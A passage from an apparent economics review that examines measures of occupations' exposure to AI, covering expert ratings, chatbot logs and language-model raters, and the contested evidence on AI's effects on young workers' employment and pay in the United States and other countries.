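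The ratings are rough. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a task doesn't count as exposed if a tool saves 45% of the time it takes. Their human raters knew a lot about language models but much less about most of the jobs. They mainly rated general activities, often without knowing which occupation each one belonged to. One such activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier cashing a cheque in person and an online merchant emailing a receipt. Barbers were rated as having fairly high exposure. When GPT-4 rated the same work, its α ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.22, although agreement was much better on β and ζ.

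A high exposure score doesn't indicate whether AI would help workers or replace them, since time saved on a task can lead to more output or to fewer jobs.

### Scores from chat logs

Chat logs can show which tasks people already do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and labels the conversations as automation, where the user hands the task over, or augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Microsoft's researchers built a similar score from about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot in September 2024.

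Anthropic then combined its logs with Eloundou's ratings in a measure it calls observed exposure. As Mouchel and colleagues set out, the score for a task is

task score = U × F × A

U is 1 if the logs contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues rated the task E1 or E2, and 0 if they rated it E0. A ranges from 0.5 to 1 because automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the share of working time each task takes.

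Suppose the logs contain 500 uses of Claude for writing a receptionist's letters, and 40% of them are automated. Then A is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. If letters take a fifth of the receptionist's time, they add 0.14 to the score. Scheduling appointments adds nothing if the logs contain only 60 uses, even though AI could help with it.

Observed exposure is far below what is possible according to the ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are feasible for AI by Eloundou's ratings, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while cooks, lifeguards and bartenders had none.

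A score of zero is hard to interpret. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had a positive score. The rest include tasks that AI can't do, tasks that people do with another company's product, and tasks too rare to reach 100 uses. Lawyers, for example, may use specialised legal software that never appears in Anthropic's logs. Factor F also guarantees some agreement with the 2023 ratings, because a task rated E0 scores zero no matter how often people use Claude for it.

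The number of chats about a task is also a poor guide to how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of all chats as

share of chats = (share of work × adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ total chats

Suppose one task makes up 2% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one chat. A second task makes up 4% of all work, a quarter of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes four chats. The second task produces four times as many chats, although its adoption rate is half as high.

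Matching chats to tasks causes further errors, because the matching software usually has no data on the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the work falls under research in the professor's field in O\*NET, but the software may assign it to a general data-analysis task that belongs to other jobs. More than 15% of the chats in OpenAI's data are matched to editing documents, a task O\*NET lists only in occupations employing 2.4% of workers. When Bick and colleagues compared the logs with their survey of what workers use AI for, the correlations across tasks were 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft.

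### Selection in the chat logs

Scores based on chat logs bring back the selection problem that scoring was meant to avoid, because people choose whether to use a chatbot and which one. Yin and Ogut report that people in computing and mathematical occupations, who make up 3.4% of American employment, produce 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of conversations from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but produce 0.7% of consumer conversations.

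Yin and Ogut work out how this affects a regression. Suppose an occupation's true exposure is E, and a one-unit rise in E changes employment by β (not the exposure score with the same letter). The researcher doesn't know E and uses a score S from chat logs instead, where

S = λE + v

Here λ is the amount by which the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit. It is above 1 if the platform's users come disproportionately from highly exposed occupations, so that the score exaggerates the differences between occupations. The error v is the part of the score unrelated to true exposure. If κ is the variance of E divided by the variance of v, the regression coefficient b approaches

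plim b = βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

as the sample grows. With κ = 4, meaning that true exposure has four times the variance of the error:

| λ | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | β × 2 ÷ 2 | 1.0β |
| 1 | β × 4 ÷ 5 | 0.8β |
| 2 | β × 8 ÷ 17 | 0.47β |

When λ is 1, the score has only random error, which shrinks the estimate by a fifth. When λ is 2, the estimate is less than half of the true effect. The estimate in the first row is correct only by coincidence. The score understates the differences between occupations, which inflates the coefficient, and random error shrinks it by the same amount. If κ were 12 instead of 4, the estimate in that row would be 1.5β. More conversations from the same kinds of users wouldn't bring the estimate closer to β.

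Part of this variation comes only from the units of the scores. Yin and Ogut convert every score to standard deviations before running their regressions, so stretching a score doesn't change their results. In those units, the estimates for the three cases in the table are 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97 of the true effect, which reverses their order. The size of the estimate then depends on how closely the score tracks true exposure.

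To test how much the choice of logs matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression with different exposure scores, using census survey data on about 13 million American workers from 2015 to 2024. With scores from unadjusted logs, the estimated fall in employment per standard deviation of exposure ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, a factor of 1.9. The smallest and largest estimates both came from consumer Claude logs, released 14 months apart. Between the two releases, Anthropic launched a coding tool, and 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

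Yin and Ogut also applied Anthropic's combined formula to consumer and business logs. In all three periods they could compare, they estimated a fall in employment with consumer logs and a rise with business logs. None of the three rises was statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for a change of sign. When they used the share of business conversations as the score, without Eloundou's ratings, the estimates were negative and significant. The formula above can't produce a change of sign either, unless one of the scores falls as true exposure rises.

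One proposed correction divides each occupation's score by its representation on the platform, which is its share of conversations divided by its share of employment. Computing occupations account for 32.3% of conversations and 3.4% of employment, so their ratio is about 9.5, and the ratio for food preparation is about 0.08. The correction reduced the estimated fall in employment from 0.19 to 0.11 points (42%) with Copilot's score and from 0.14 to 0.01 points (93%) with Anthropic's combined score. The corrected estimate with Anthropic's score was no longer distinguishable from zero.

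The 93% may be too large. The correction assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its number of conversations, but Anthropic's published formula depends only on whether a task has passed 100 uses. Dividing such a score by representation favours occupations with many workers and few conversations, though the number of workers in an occupation shouldn't affect how much of its work AI can do. After the correction, the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large.

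Six of the ten scores also showed a pre-trend, which better measurement of exposure would not necessarily remove.

The choice of logs also affects whether job projections seem to support a score. Anthropic found that official projections of job growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, and took this as some validation of its measure. Yin and Ogut repeated the exercise with other data and found that projected growth was 1.5 points lower per standard deviation of exposure using Copilot's score, but 1.7 points higher using ChatGPT's logs. Because the projections are forecasts, agreement with them would not show that AI had affected any job.

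### How well scores predict who uses AI

According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, nobody can yet check exposure scores against evidence. A survey by Bick and colleagues allows a partial check, since it records how many workers in each occupation use generative AI. They compared the survey's results from August 2025 to May 2026 with Eloundou's three scores and three others. One, from 2018, rates how well tasks suit machine learning. Michael Webb's score compares tasks with the text of AI patents, and the score by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans matches the abilities a job needs with those that AI has shown.

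| Score | Share of the variation in AI use across occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% |
| Eloundou's α (E1 only) | 4.5% |
| Overlap with AI patents | 22.8% |
| Eloundou's β (E1 and half of E2) | 40.2% |
| Eloundou's ζ (E1 and all of E2) | 49.6% |
| Abilities matched with AI's | 52.9% |

The best scores explain about half of the variation, and some of the rest must be sampling error, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. Eloundou's scores did better when they gave more weight to software that didn't exist in early 2023.

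The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. A worker's occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in use between workers, and the two best scores explain only 8 to 9%. An exposure score can't distinguish between two people in the same job, and most of the variation in use is between such people.

Among its largest errors, ζ predicted far too much AI use by receptionists (54% predicted, 7.6% actual), bank tellers, medical secretaries and customer service staff. Bick and colleagues suggest that rigid procedures, rules about confidential data and limited technical skills hold these workers back. The score predicted too little use by chief executives and information security analysts, who have more freedom to decide how they work. It also underestimated use by construction equipment operators and laundry workers, though their high use may be sampling error.

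If clerical workers rarely use AI themselves, their own use is less likely to have caused a fall in clerical employment. AI could still be the cause if employers install software that does clerical work without the clerks, which surveys of workers would largely miss.

In a working paper, Rai argues that Eloundou's ratings and the Felten score largely measure how much mental work a job involves. If so, the scores would still predict chatbot use fairly well, because people who do mental work are more likely to use chatbots. But a regression on the scores would also attribute to AI whatever else changed for these workers.

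### Scores that depend on the rater

Rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave three newer models Eloundou's rubric and the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the rater, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. Yin reports in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

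Some of this gap may reflect progress in AI, if newer models assume more capable AI when they rate a task. Higher scores also distort a regression less than a headline count of exposed workers, because doubling every score leaves the ranking of occupations unchanged. But the raters also ranked occupations differently. In data on American counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment and another's gave a rise, and rescaling alone can't reverse the sign of an estimate. The rise wasn't statistically significant, so this is evidence that the estimated fall depends on the choice of rater, not that exposure creates jobs.

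Other evidence gives more support to the broad ranking. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric with three recent models as raters, and each model's scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with Eloundou's β. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when the comparison left out tasks screened out as physical work. Raters agree that AI can do more for an office worker than for a roofer, but they agree much less about which office work it can do. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

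Replacing ratings with a test of what AI can do also changes the results. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) ran simulations of people using a model for their tasks and found that 46.6% of occupations had at least half of their tasks at medium or high exposure. When a model rated the tasks from a rubric instead, the share was 68.7%. Policy analyses still rely mainly on the 2023 scores, according to Lund and colleagues.

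### What an exposure regression estimates

A typical study puts the scores into a difference-in-differences regression:

Yₒₜ = aₒ + cₜ + δ(Eₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Yₒₜ is log average pay or log employment in occupation o at time t. The occupation's fixed effect is aₒ, and cₜ covers changes common to all occupations. Eₒ is the exposure score, and Postₜ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. If Y is log pay and δ is −0.02, pay in an occupation that scores 0.7 fell by about 1% relative to pay in one that scores 0.2.

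Even with a perfect score and parallel trends, δ is the effect of being in an occupation that AI could change, relative to one that it couldn't, because the equation doesn't include whether anyone used AI. It resembles the intention-to-treat effect in a trial that randomises the offer of a tool, except that nobody assigned the occupations at random.

As in those trials, researchers can try to estimate the effect of using AI by dividing δ by the difference in adoption. If pay in exposed occupations falls by 0.4% relative to the rest and adoption is 40 percentage points higher there, the estimate is a 1% fall in pay for each worker who uses AI because of their occupation. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a study of firms, makes this kind of calculation for productivity but calls it a strong assumption that exposure matters only through AI use.

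Workers might lose pay because their employer automates part of their job, because competing firms use AI to cut prices, or because clients do the work themselves with a chatbot. If these channels account for 0.3 percentage points of the 0.4% fall, the effect of a worker's own use of AI is 0.1% ÷ 0.4, or 0.25%, instead of 1%. The 0.4% is still a correct estimate of the effect of working in an exposed occupation.

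The missing intercept problem also remains. If office workers who lose their jobs look for work in shops, they may lower pay there too, and cₜ includes the part of the fall that both groups share.

Expectations can also change pay and employment before anyone in an occupation uses AI. Managers may stop hiring for jobs they think AI will soon do, which Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested as an explanation for the early fall in junior employment at American firms. Students may avoid the same jobs, which would reduce the number of applicants and could raise pay for those who remain. The δ in an exposure regression includes both responses, even if AI turns out to be unable to do the work.

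## Employment and pay in occupations exposed to AI

The best-known estimate based on exposure scores comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. They released the first version in August 2025 and estimated the shortfall at 19% in the August 2026 version. Other economists attribute the decline to rising interest rates, remote work or the end of a pandemic hiring boom, all of which affected many of the same occupations.

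### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. A sample this large makes it possible to track narrow groups, such as bookkeepers in their early twenties, for which the government's monthly household survey is too small. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings for Eloundou and colleagues' β score.

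They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed of the five groups.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had it also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, it would have reached 1.10 times its November 2022 level instead of 0.89 times. The shortfall is

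1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. This calculation needs no regression, but it does assume parallel trends, since it takes growth in the less exposed occupations as the counterfactual for the rest. Nearly half of the 21-point difference comes from that growth and not from the decline.

Some of the growth in less exposed occupations may be a result of the decline in exposed ones. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and five who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The relative decline is then 1 − 95 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, although the exposed occupations lost only 5% of their young workers. In the ADP data, the two exposed groups employed about 57% of workers this age in November 2022. Their decline alone would have reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations limited the drop to about 2%.

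Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as a comparison group because a fall in demand for software, for example, should also reduce employment among experienced developers. But firms that are short of work often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so an ordinary slowdown can also reduce employment most among young workers.

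The gap in young people's employment between highly exposed jobs and jobs with little exposure comes from hiring. Since 2022, American workers of all ages have been less likely to start or leave a job. Young people's departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure, so dismissals can't explain the gap. Hiring rates for the two groups of jobs moved apart after 2022.

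Earlier versions of the study reported headline declines of 13% and then 16%, from regressions that controlled for anything affecting a whole firm in a given month. The simple calculation gives 15% for July 2025, so by a consistent measure the gap widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months. The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations, which affected the firm-level regressions more than the simple comparison. Those regressions still point to a decline, but the precision of the estimate varies with the sample. The new headline figure is easier to check, but it does not control for the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work at firms that were doing badly.

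The study's most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's chat logs. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's Claude users delegated their tasks to it. The estimate shrinks steadily with age, to less than 1 point for workers over 50. Collaborative use of Claude had no clear relationship with young people's employment. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the logs overrepresent programmers, and occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude may also be the ones that hired too many junior workers in 2021.

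The decline was also largest in the states that use Claude most relative to their labour force, at about 19% for the most exposed young workers. This is weaker evidence, because those states probably also have many technology firms, which had other reasons to cut recruitment.

### Adding controls

To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared 608 occupations at firms with records going back to January 2018. They regressed each occupation's employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026 on its exposure group, then added other characteristics of the occupation. The table gives the difference in growth between the most and least exposed groups, where −0.179 means −17.9 percentage points.

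| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.173 | 0.040 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and college share together | −0.080 | 0.057 |

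Controlling for interest rates does not change the estimate, controlling for remote work changes it slightly, and adding education halves it. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so the data are consistent with both no effect and the full original estimate.

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms lowers it slightly. This counts against two explanations specific to software. One is that technology companies were correcting their pandemic hiring. The other is that a 2022 change in American tax law made programmers more expensive by stopping firms from immediately deducting development costs.

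### A decline that began before ChatGPT

AI can't have caused a decline that started before firms could use it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, examined 238 million American job adverts and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November.

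Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have acted so quickly after ChatGPT's release. In software development and customer service, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main examples, nearly half of the decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT into their own software in March 2023, and it released a version with security guarantees for businesses that August. Managers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but that can't explain the decline in the months before ChatGPT's release.

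Their explanation for the effect on the young is arithmetic. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group loses a quarter of its members because no new 22-year-olds join. The 26-to-30 group stays the same size because the former 25-year-olds replace the workers who turn 31. A hiring freeze that treated all ages alike would therefore look as if it targeted the young. Adverts for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations did fall at about the same rate.

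By the same arithmetic, if people join only at 22 and recruitment drops permanently by 20%, the youngest group shrinks by 5% of its original size each year for four years, then stays 20% below where it started. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a gap that was still widening in early 2026, but only if hiring never recovered, because the group would refill after a temporary slowdown.

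Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs normally have more similar hiring rates, so a general hiring freeze should have caused less divergence between them.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed groups, such as computing, normally have a risk 20 to 80% lower than workers in groups such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters from 2023 onwards. Risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, instead of rising further as AI spread.

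Frank and colleagues measure the gap as a percentage, so a general rise in unemployment can shrink it. If unemployment rose from 2% to 3% in exposed occupations and from 5% to 6% in others, both rates would have risen by one point, but the exposed group's advantage would have shrunk from 60% to 50%. This may be part of what happened. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Unemployment claims also miss most people looking for their first job, because they usually don't qualify for benefits.

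Frank and colleagues studied new graduates using the online profiles of about 10.6 million people. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, but the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs overall, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

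In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work survived the lockdowns better. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if a boom had simply ended, employment would have fallen back to its old level and stopped there, whereas the decline has continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against a simple correction, but it doesn't show that anything changed when ChatGPT appeared. The fall of 13 points took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the fall of 17 points took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. On these figures, the decline was no faster after the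 release than before it.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded that the decline before 2024 was probably due at least partly to factors other than AI. When they controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, the decline became significant only in 2024. SIEPR's review also finds AI a more plausible cause from 2024, by which time more firms had adopted it and the models had improved. But the 2024 date comes from the firm-level regressions, which later proved sensitive to how the researchers matched job titles.

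### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as vacancies in exposed occupations peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

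Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no role for interest rates, while Frank and colleagues, using a different test, find a large one. The ADP regression controls for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which other economists estimated from changes in monetary policy before 2020. By that measure, the sensitive occupations are ones like construction that score low on AI exposure, which helps explain why the control leaves the estimate at −0.178. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends mostly on goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

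Frank and colleagues allow interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others by including the product of an occupation's exposure and the Federal Reserve's rate in their regression. A rate of 5% then predicts most of the fall in exposed workers' advantage, and the terms for the period after ChatGPT's release add almost nothing. If the product is left out, the same data show a large and highly significant effect of exposure after the release.

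This test allows for a link that the older measure could miss, but it relies on little variation. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, as generative AI arrived, so a variable that rises with rates can also pick up the effects of AI. The two explanations differ more in what they predict for later years. Rates have since fallen, which should have helped young workers in exposed jobs if high rates were the main problem, but in the ADP data their position kept worsening through June 2026.

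### Remote work

Working from home could reduce junior hiring even if AI had no effect on it. New employees need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research on software engineers in which sitting near colleagues increased the feedback they received by 18.3%. If juniors take more of their seniors' time and learn more slowly, a firm has less reason to hire them.

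Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI can assist, and the two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Lambert and Schindler compared them using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Each kind of exposure, taken alone, predicts a similar decline in the junior share of new hires, of around 5 percentage points by 2025 when moving from one standard deviation below average exposure to one above. When they included both in the same regression, the estimate for remote work held up, but the one for AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

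That is roughly the difference in remote work between a carpenter and a financial analyst. Compared with carpentry, financial analysis had shifted about one in 20 new hires from junior to senior workers.

When a regression includes two closely related measures, it tends to attribute more of the effect to the more accurate one. If AI caused the whole decline, but exposure scores measured AI's reach badly and the remote-work score happened to track it well, the regression would attribute much of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler found in simulations that the AI score would need an implausibly large random error to produce their result. But they simulated only random errors, and errors in exposure scores can be systematic, as when different raters rank the same office jobs differently.

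Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar mixes of occupations and found that those advertising remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025. This is stronger evidence than a score because it is based on what firms did. But firms choose whether to offer remote work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that those offering it were more likely to adopt generative AI later. Some of the apparent effect of remote work might therefore be an effect of AI.

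The ADP data lead to a different result even with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, which shrinks the estimate only from −0.179 to −0.152. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's regression as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the two teams defined juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the position, according to online career profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worker's age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job counts as junior only under the first definition.

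The few occupations where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ are the most informative. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work remotely and have relatively low AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, both among jobs that people can do from home and among those they can't. Remote work can't directly explain the slower growth in jobs that people can't do from home. Lambert and Schindler say that their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

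### Education

Education is the most important control, and economists disagree about whether to include it. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, students who were at school or university during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have hired fewer of them as a result. In that case, exposed occupations lost young workers because they employ many graduates, and the estimate that controls for education (−0.091) is closer to the truth than the one that does not (−0.179).

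AI may affect graduates because of what they learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI most easily replaces codified knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach in a classroom. If so, an occupation's college share partly measures its exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of the effect they want to estimate. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range. The same problem arose in the 1990s dispute over how computers affected pay. Controlling for schooling eliminated the estimated effect in Krueger's comparison of occupations, though not in his comparison of individual workers, and may also have removed part of the true effect.

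Controlling for college share requires comparing occupations with similar college shares but different exposure to AI, and the data contain few of these. No occupation in the least exposed group has a college share above 35%, so that group has no graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. The regression therefore relies on occupations with moderate exposure, which is one reason the standard error rises by half when college share is added.

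Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and the more exposed occupations did little worse than the others. This pattern is consistent with a general slump in demand for graduates. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extended to workers aged up to 30. A slump confined to graduates can't explain that difference. AI and a graduate slump may both have reduced employment, with AI contributing more to the decline in jobs such as customer service than in jobs such as management consulting.

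### A smaller gap in the national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP records with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP records, employment of the youngest workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

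The ADP and survey estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew 7.4 points less in exposed occupations in the ADP data but 24.5 points more in the survey. Some young office workers who would once have joined a bank or a consultancy may have gone to hospitals, schools and government offices. The ADP sample would miss much of this shift if it didn't include those employers. It also leaves out new firms, because the researchers kept only firms with records for the whole period.

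Part of the difference may come from how the survey weights respondents. The Census Bureau revised its estimates of immigration in 2024, which changed those weights. In unweighted counts, the national gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's.

By mid-2026 the gap between the most and least exposed groups in the ADP data had reached 20.5 points. If the national gap were still one-sixth as large, it would be about 3 points, or about 8 at the upper end of the survey's margin of error. That ratio may well have changed since 2024, but the 19% shortfall applies to the firms in the ADP sample, not to young Americans in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending it to the whole economy.

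### Pay

Workers can lose from AI without losing their jobs if their pay grows more slowly. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses official US data on pay and employment in knowledge-intensive industries from 2018 to 2025 to compare occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI with those at the 10th. By 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment.

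Pay fell more for new jobs. In data from Revelio Labs up to June 2026, wages in job adverts fell by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%. Pay fell most in junior positions, by about 7.5%, and it fell for juniors of every age, including those over 40. In senior positions, the estimated fall was not statistically significant.

The employment results are compatible with the ADP findings. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 2%. A study that combines all ages could easily miss a change of that size.

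The pay results are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations, and no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay among young new hires. Their measure omits bonuses, commission and shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed jobs, but starting salaries should still have shown a fall of the size that Azar and colleagues report. Revelio, the data source for Azar and colleagues, doesn't observe most starting pay. It estimates it from job adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, so a change in job titles could look like a change in pay. The 8.7% fall avoids this problem because it comes from wages stated in adverts, but not every employer states a wage.

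Azar and colleagues also controlled for remote work and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year. They say this rules out remote work and the business cycle as explanations, but that claim is too strong for the 4.9% estimate, which compares occupations within an industry. Their industries include cleaning and security firms as well as banks. If pay for low-paid jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, pay in exposed occupations would fall behind even if AI had no effect on it. The Revelio estimates are less open to this objection because exposure in those data also varies between firms employing people in the same occupation, and the results held when the researchers compared only within occupations.

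Azar and colleagues attribute the lower pay to a lack of other job offers. The share of workers in exposed occupations who left their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual rate. Nearly all of the fall was in moves straight to another job, and exposed workers were no more likely to end up out of work for long. They also became less likely to leave a firm because it paid badly, which allows employers to hold pay down without losing staff.

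This fits the ADP finding that the change came through hiring. When firms recruit less for an occupation, graduates struggle to enter it and people already working in it have fewer jobs to move to. But a hiring slowdown would have both effects whatever its cause, so the agreement between the studies is not separate evidence that AI was responsible.

### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. It also reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, and redundancies in finance and computing that firms attribute to AI, sometimes to cover other reasons. At the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais report on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of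 those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. These are managers' forecasts, and they don't single out young workers.

Canadian data show a weak job market for almost everyone. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They couldn't tell whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, which summarizes the study, Canadian firms have hired less in both exposed and unexposed jobs since ChatGPT's release. MoneySense reports that a newer Statistics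 Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 for workers in highly exposed occupations relative to others, because unemployed people take longer to find work in those occupations. People in exposed jobs were no more likely to lose or leave them. This matches the American pattern of less hiring without more dismissals, but a change measured from 2019 also includes any effects of the pandemic and its aftermath.

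Norway should be a good place to detect an effect, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, more than twice the European Union average of 15%. Using three methods, researchers there compared young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations before and after the tools became widely available, and found no evidence that AI had made the young particularly vulnerable (Norwegian SciTech News, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026). In Sweden, researchers at Örebro University and the institute Ratio attribute the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy but think generative AI partly explains a significant drop in young people's employment. In Denmark, junior jobs fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

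*Young people, labour markets and AI* (OECD, 2026) reports that young people's position relative to other workers began to worsen across OECD countries before large language models appeared. AI could still have made this existing problem worse, which would be consistent with a gap that keeps widening in America. But in countries where exposed and unexposed jobs have weakened together, AI can explain little of the decline.

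### Evidence that could separate the explanations

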